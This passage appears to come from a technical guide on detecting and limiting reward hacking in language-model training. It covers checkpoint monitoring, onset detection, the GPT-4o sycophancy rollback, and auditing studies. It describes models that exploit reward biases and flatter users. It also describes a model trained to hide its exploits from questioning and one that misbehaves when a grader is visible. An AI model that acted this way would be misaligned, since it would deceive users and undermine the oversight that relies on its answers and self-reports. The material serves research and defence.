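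After this correction, length-adjusted win rates fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the selected answers dropped by 3.6 percentage points for one model. The other method, Fein and colleagues' projection, improved quality for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the projection paper and the survey, so the survey's criticism also applies to their own method.

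### A test protocol for repairs

Lamparth and colleagues recommend four checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

1. Use the repaired reward in best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run, and report how the quality of the resulting answers changes.
2. Measure other features in those answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report how widely the reward model's scores spread before and after the repair.
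4. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, and estimate the bias among answers to the same prompt.

For advice or essays, the hardest part is measuring true quality. TriviaQA has an answer key, but judging answers to the diabetes question takes a medically qualified reader or a judge whose errors differ from the reward model's. The protocol can also detect a new bias only in the features it measures, so a policy that became more formal or more alarming would pass if no one measured those traits.

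### The case for single-bias repairs

The theorem shows that an audit score can't guarantee that repairing one bias at a time will succeed, but it doesn't show that such repairs usually fail. Some clearly help. With the repaired RM-Mistral-7B, both of Liu and colleagues' policies became less verbose and less sycophantic, two of the three features in the protocol, with no loss in judged quality.

The classification is also stricter than a developer needs. It counts both increases and decreases in other irrelevant features, so a length correction that also reduced flattery would count as a contaminated success. A developer could also reasonably accept a small rise in confidence if the answers became much better.

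Another limitation of the GRPO experiment is that Lamparth and colleagues chose fixed length penalties instead of estimating the reward model's bias and removing that amount. The Skywork model only slightly preferred longer answers to the same prompt, and in mathematics it already scored long answers too low. Yet at the highest penalty setting, an answer gained 2.4 points for being 30 tokens shorter. The runs therefore show the effect of strong pressure for short answers, and a correction matched to the measured bias might have done no harm. They also involved only one small policy and one reward model.

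These replies are good reasons to use a repair, but not to skip testing the trained policy. A small test would have been enough to detect the 15-percentage-point drop in accuracy on TriviaQA. With 400 questions for each policy, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points.

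## Monitoring the training run and checking the trained model

A test of the finished policy can show that training went wrong, but not when, and by then the best version may be lost. A developer can avoid this by saving a checkpoint (a copy of the policy's weights) every 25 steps or so and testing each one on the same held-out prompts, using several measurements because no single one is enough.

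| Logged at each checkpoint | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Whether the policy is still learning from the reward | Whether the answers are getting better |
| Score from a judge in another model family | Gains that depend on the training judge's own errors | Biases that both judges share |
| Length | Padding | Whether the extra text helps the reader |
| Expressed confidence | Caveats disappearing | Whether the confidence is justified, unless the answers are known |
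| Agreement with a mistaken user | Growing sycophancy about facts | Undeserved praise |
| Samples read by people | Faults that no one thought to measure | Rare faults, because people can read only a small sample |

The Rubric Dropout experiments tracked the gap between the two judges' scores, which is a warning sign when it grows. With rubrics, the exploitation rate also shows how much of the policy's newly gained credit is undeserved. But both judges' scores can rise together, as they did when the gold judge mistakenly gave high scores to a Llama policy's deceptive refusals.

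The developer needs to measure length, confidence and agreement separately because pressure on one can shift another, as in the length-penalty runs of Lamparth and colleagues. To measure agreement, the developer can ask each question with and without a user's wrong opinion and count how often the answer changes to match that opinion. Some of the confidence prompts should have known answers, so that the developer can check that the policy is still less confident when it is wrong.

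Readers should compare each new answer with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt, without knowing which is which. A random sample gives a fair estimate of quality. The answers on which the two judges disagree most are also worth reading because they are more likely to contain an exploit. The developer should report these separately.

### How soon a policy finds a bias

How often to test depends on how quickly reward hacking develops. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by adding known biases to a judge. In their training environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric and another looks for a single chosen feature. The policy trains on

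$$r_{\text{proxy}}=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The researchers log both parts, so they can see how much of any rise in reward comes from the bonus. If the proxy reward is on average 0.1 above the clean score, a fifth of the answers have the feature.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (instruction-following) and HealthBench, and tried four judge biases on each: a preference for particular words (such as "empower" or a closing "feel free"), a fixed format (such as a three-part structure), a warm closing tone, or the policy's praise of its own answer. They defined hacking as starting when both the gap between the two rewards and the share of top-scoring answers containing the favoured feature passed set thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds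 and took the most common starting step.

| Prompts | Added bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | Step 482 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | Step 383 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | Step 116 | Step 132 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | Never | – |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | Step 454 |
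| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | Step 91 | Step 86 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 | Step 75 |
| HealthBench | Format | – | Never | – |

The policy exploited six of the eight biases. A short trial run would have missed both cases of self-praise, so a run that shows no problems at step 400 can still develop them later.

Self-praise also did the most damage on HealthBench. The policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean score and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. After training on VerInstruct prompts, the policy scored 23.7 with the bonus and 33.3 without it on IFBench, a separate test of instruction-following. Yet on Arena-Hard, which a language model judges, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge has some of the same biases that the policy learned to exploit.

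Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. On HealthBench, the share of top-scoring answers containing the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A developer who tested every 50 steps could find the words in almost none of these answers at one checkpoint and in most of them at the next. The format bias on VerInstruct was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format only 66% of the time and the others at least 95%, so the format probably spread slowly because it was hard to write.

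### The odds ratio

Wang and colleagues explain the different starting times by how often a feature appears in good answers before any hacking. They take the answers from the first 60 steps and count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Suppose 1,000 early answers divide as follows (the counts are invented):

| | With self-praise | Without self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 20 | 380 |
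| Unsuccessful | 60 | 540 |

The odds of self-praise are 20/380, or 0.053, among successful answers and 60/540, or 0.111, among unsuccessful ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.47. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers, and a higher ratio means it is more common in successful ones.

This probably happens because ordinary learning reinforces any feature that accompanies success. If good answers often end with "feel free to ask", training on the clean score alone makes that ending more common, and the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn from it. When the ratio is low, ordinary learning discourages the feature, and the bonus has to outweigh that effect.

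Within each set of prompts, hacking always began sooner for biases with higher odds ratios. Over all six runs, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the starting step is −0.83. This correlation is strong, but it comes from only six runs, and further runs with other bonus sizes weaken the pattern. At $\alpha=0.3$, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), yet hacking began 183 steps later. The same reversal occurred at $\alpha=1$. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that the relationship held at every bonus size they tried. The odds ratio may be useful for ranking suspected biases on one task, but it can't predict the step at which hacking will begin.

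The ratio also does not reflect how rare a feature is. If both counts of self-praise in the example were ten times smaller, the ratio would still be about 0.5, but the policy would receive the bonus only a tenth as often. In GRPO, a feature that appears in one answer in a thousand is absent from about 98% of groups of 16, and the bonus has no effect in those groups. Wang and colleagues suggest rarity as the reason two biases went unexploited, and expect that longer training might change this.

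A developer without a clean score can use a second judge's score to define success. The calculation also requires a list of suspected features, which the developer can get from the bias tests described earlier.

### Finding the onset in the logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the start of hacking from ordinary training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers, step numbers and total scores, but not the clean scores or the name of the added bias. It can read answers from any step, run Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses. The version using Qwen3.5-plus came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of the six runs. In the sixth, which had the format bias, its estimate of step 383 was 82 steps late. However, that bias spread so gradually that the twelve threshold pairs gave starting steps from 301 to 443, a range that includes the agent's estimate.

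The cost was about five cents per run at the API prices of the time. A simpler monitor used the same model to judge three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when it was given the scores. Each answer looked fine by itself, and the change was visible only when answers were compared over time.

All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias. The agent was better at finding when the change happened than at identifying it. For example, it described the tone bias on HealthBench as padding. A person should therefore read the answers around the suspected step before changing the reward.

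The agent's successful searches suggest a procedure that people can follow too:

1. Read high-scoring answers from late in the run and note any feature that looks out of place.
2. Count that feature at widely spaced checkpoints.
3. Read more closely around the checkpoints where it starts to rise.
4. Check that it was rare before the rise, and that it still earns a high reward afterwards.

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can show that something changed, but not when. In one development run, an agent with a different model did this and placed the start of hacking at step 631, the last checkpoint, although it had begun around step 116.

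### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running several strong judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a judge, the self-internalisation gap. A policy usually writes better answers when it can see the rubric, and successful training should make it write similar answers without the rubric. The gap measures how far the policy is from doing so.

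At each checkpoint, the developer adds the rubric to the policy's instructions and samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The policy then computes the average log-probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$) and once with the prompt alone ($\ell_{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is the average difference over all the answers:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{prompt}}-\ell_{\text{rubric}}\big)$$

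The gap is normally negative because the answers were more likely under the instructions used to generate them. Suppose an answer has an average log-probability of −0.60 per token with the rubric and −0.90 without it. The gap is −0.30, so a typical token is only 0.74 times as probable without the rubric. If the gap later rises to −0.15, that ratio rises to 0.86, and the policy has moved closer to what it would write with the rubric in its prompt.

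In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak grader, the gap and the panel's reward both rose and then levelled off or fell, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end and so gave no reason to stop. In the medical runs with the weak grader, the gap peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's reward for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion-parameter policy.

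Longer answers don't explain the result. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. If length alone were closing the gap, the gap should have closed more steadily with the weak grader, but it stalled with that grader.

These correlations make the signal look more precise than it is. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly even if they peak at different times, and 100 steps is about a fifth of these runs. The developer can also see the peak only after the policy has passed it, and so needs saved checkpoints to go back to. For the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The benefit of stopping at the peak was small by this measure.

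The most important limit of the gap is that it measures only progress towards the rubric, so it does not detect errors that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the starting model.

The policy must also write good answers when it has the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the runs with the weak grader. Throughout training, the panel scored such answers 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science, far above the policy's ordinary answers. A small policy that can't follow a long rubric might fail this check. The method does not apply directly to a scalar reward model, which has no rubric to show the policy.

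### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can run many checks and still release a sycophantic model if the checks share the reward's bias. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

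The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by themselves, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

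The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the new model seemed popular in a test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no deployment test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

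The user test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward. If users prefer answers that agree with them, a more agreeable model scores higher on both the reward and the test. Counting how often the new model sided with mistaken users might have revealed the change, because the count doesn't depend on whether users liked the answer.

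By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, the company said it would change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

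This account is credible about which checks OpenAI ran, but less conclusive about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from training without the new thumbs-up reward signal, so that signal may have been the main cause or only one of several.

### Auditing a model that has learned about reward-model biases

Experiments at Anthropic show why auditors can't trust a trained model to tell them whether it is exploiting its reward. In 2025, researchers there trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and hide that it was doing so, then had four teams of people investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with the open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

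They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for unnecessary decimal places or for film recommendations at the end of an answer. They then used DPO to favour answers that exploited many of these biases. They held out five biases for testing by removing every training example in which one of them applied, so the model had read about these five but had never trained on an example of exploiting them.

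DPO nevertheless made the model exploit both the biases it had trained on and the held-out ones more often. This suggests that it had learned to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, not just a list of habits. Ordinary fine-tuning on high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way. Penalising the known exploits may therefore leave others that the model can infer from what it has read.

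At this stage, an automated red team often got the model to describe the biases by questioning it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model to resist such questioning. Its admissions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew about the biases, but it still exploited them at the same rate.

They also tried two less direct methods. One has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other has it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. In the original experiment, these methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Both essentially failed on the new model after its concealment training.

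Sheshadri and colleagues found more promising evidence inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that researchers can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the training documents about reward-model biases, which suggests that the model had linked these different habits to one idea. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers knew what they were looking for and did not test whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not know.

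This experiment was artificial because the model's training documents described the biases directly. In an ordinary run, a policy may exploit the reward model's preference for confident answers without having any description of that preference to reveal or hide. In both cases, the habits appear in the answers. The model that denied any hidden aim still wrote that July has "31.0 days", so comparing answers before and after training is a better check than asking the model to explain itself.

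### When the model behaves differently in a test

A model may also behave differently when it appears to be taking a test. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The rewards came from programmatic graders that checked whether the model had completed each task, so the study is not direct evidence about learned rewards.

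The trained model often hacked and cheated on graded tasks. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, it did things it otherwise refused to do when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

It is uncertain whether biases from learned rewards are confined in the same way. Astral Codex Ten reports that the reinforcement-learning researcher John Schulman suggested that models can hack automatic graders but can only flatter or otherwise game graders that use rubrics, and that they may treat people more like rubric graders. GPT-4o's sycophancy fits this view, since it appeared in ordinary conversations with users. A developer can test whether a bias is confined to grading by giving the policy the same requests with and without a sentence about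 grading, and comparing the rates of flattery, unsupported confidence and harmful compliance. An evaluation made up of ordinary conversations would miss a problem that appears only with the sentence.

### A worked stopping decision

Suppose a developer trains a policy to answer health questions like the one about the father's diabetes. Two judges from different families score its answers to 500 prompts at each checkpoint. The developer also checks for a caveat on 400 prompts where a doctor considers one necessary, and for agreement on 400 prompts in which the user is mistaken. At each checkpoint, readers compare 100 answers with the starting policy's. (All the numbers are invented.)

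| Step | Training judge | Second judge | Words | Necessary caveat present | Sides with mistaken user | Readers prefer new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 210 | 62% | 12% | – |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 235 | 61% | 12% | 59% |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 260 | 59% | 14% | 66% |
| 300 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 335 | 43% | 22% | 58% |
| 400 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 420 | 29% | 31% | 44% |

Before the run, the developer wrote down a rule for choosing a checkpoint. The rule excludes any checkpoint where the rate of caveats or agreement has worsened by more than five percentage points since the start. From the rest, the developer chooses the one with the highest second-judge score, unless an earlier checkpoint scores within 0.02 of it, in which case the developer chooses the earlier one. That margin is about two standard errors of the difference between checkpoints.

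The training judge's score would lead the developer to choose step 400, even though most readers prefer the starting policy to the policy at that step. The second judge slightly favours step 300, but its lead of 0.01 over step 200 is within the margin of error. By step 300, the policy sides with mistaken users ten percentage points more often than at the start and gives nearly a third fewer of the necessary caveats. Its rate of agreement with mistaken users rises from 14% to 22% between steps 200 and 300. This rise is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The readers' figures for these two steps differ by only eight points, with a standard error of about seven, so the developer could not have chosen between the steps from those figures alone.

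The rule selects step 200. The developer stops the run and reads answers from the checkpoints saved between steps 200 and 300 to find out what the policy had started to exploit. Continuing from step 300 with a corrected reward would first have to undo the behavior the policy learned after step 200, so any further training should restart from step 200.

The 66% reader preference at step 200 may be partly luck, because it is the highest of four results. Before releasing this version, the developer should repeat the reader comparison and the agreement test on new prompts. If readers then prefer its answers only about half the time, the run has produced no improvement they can detect, however much both judges' scores have risen.
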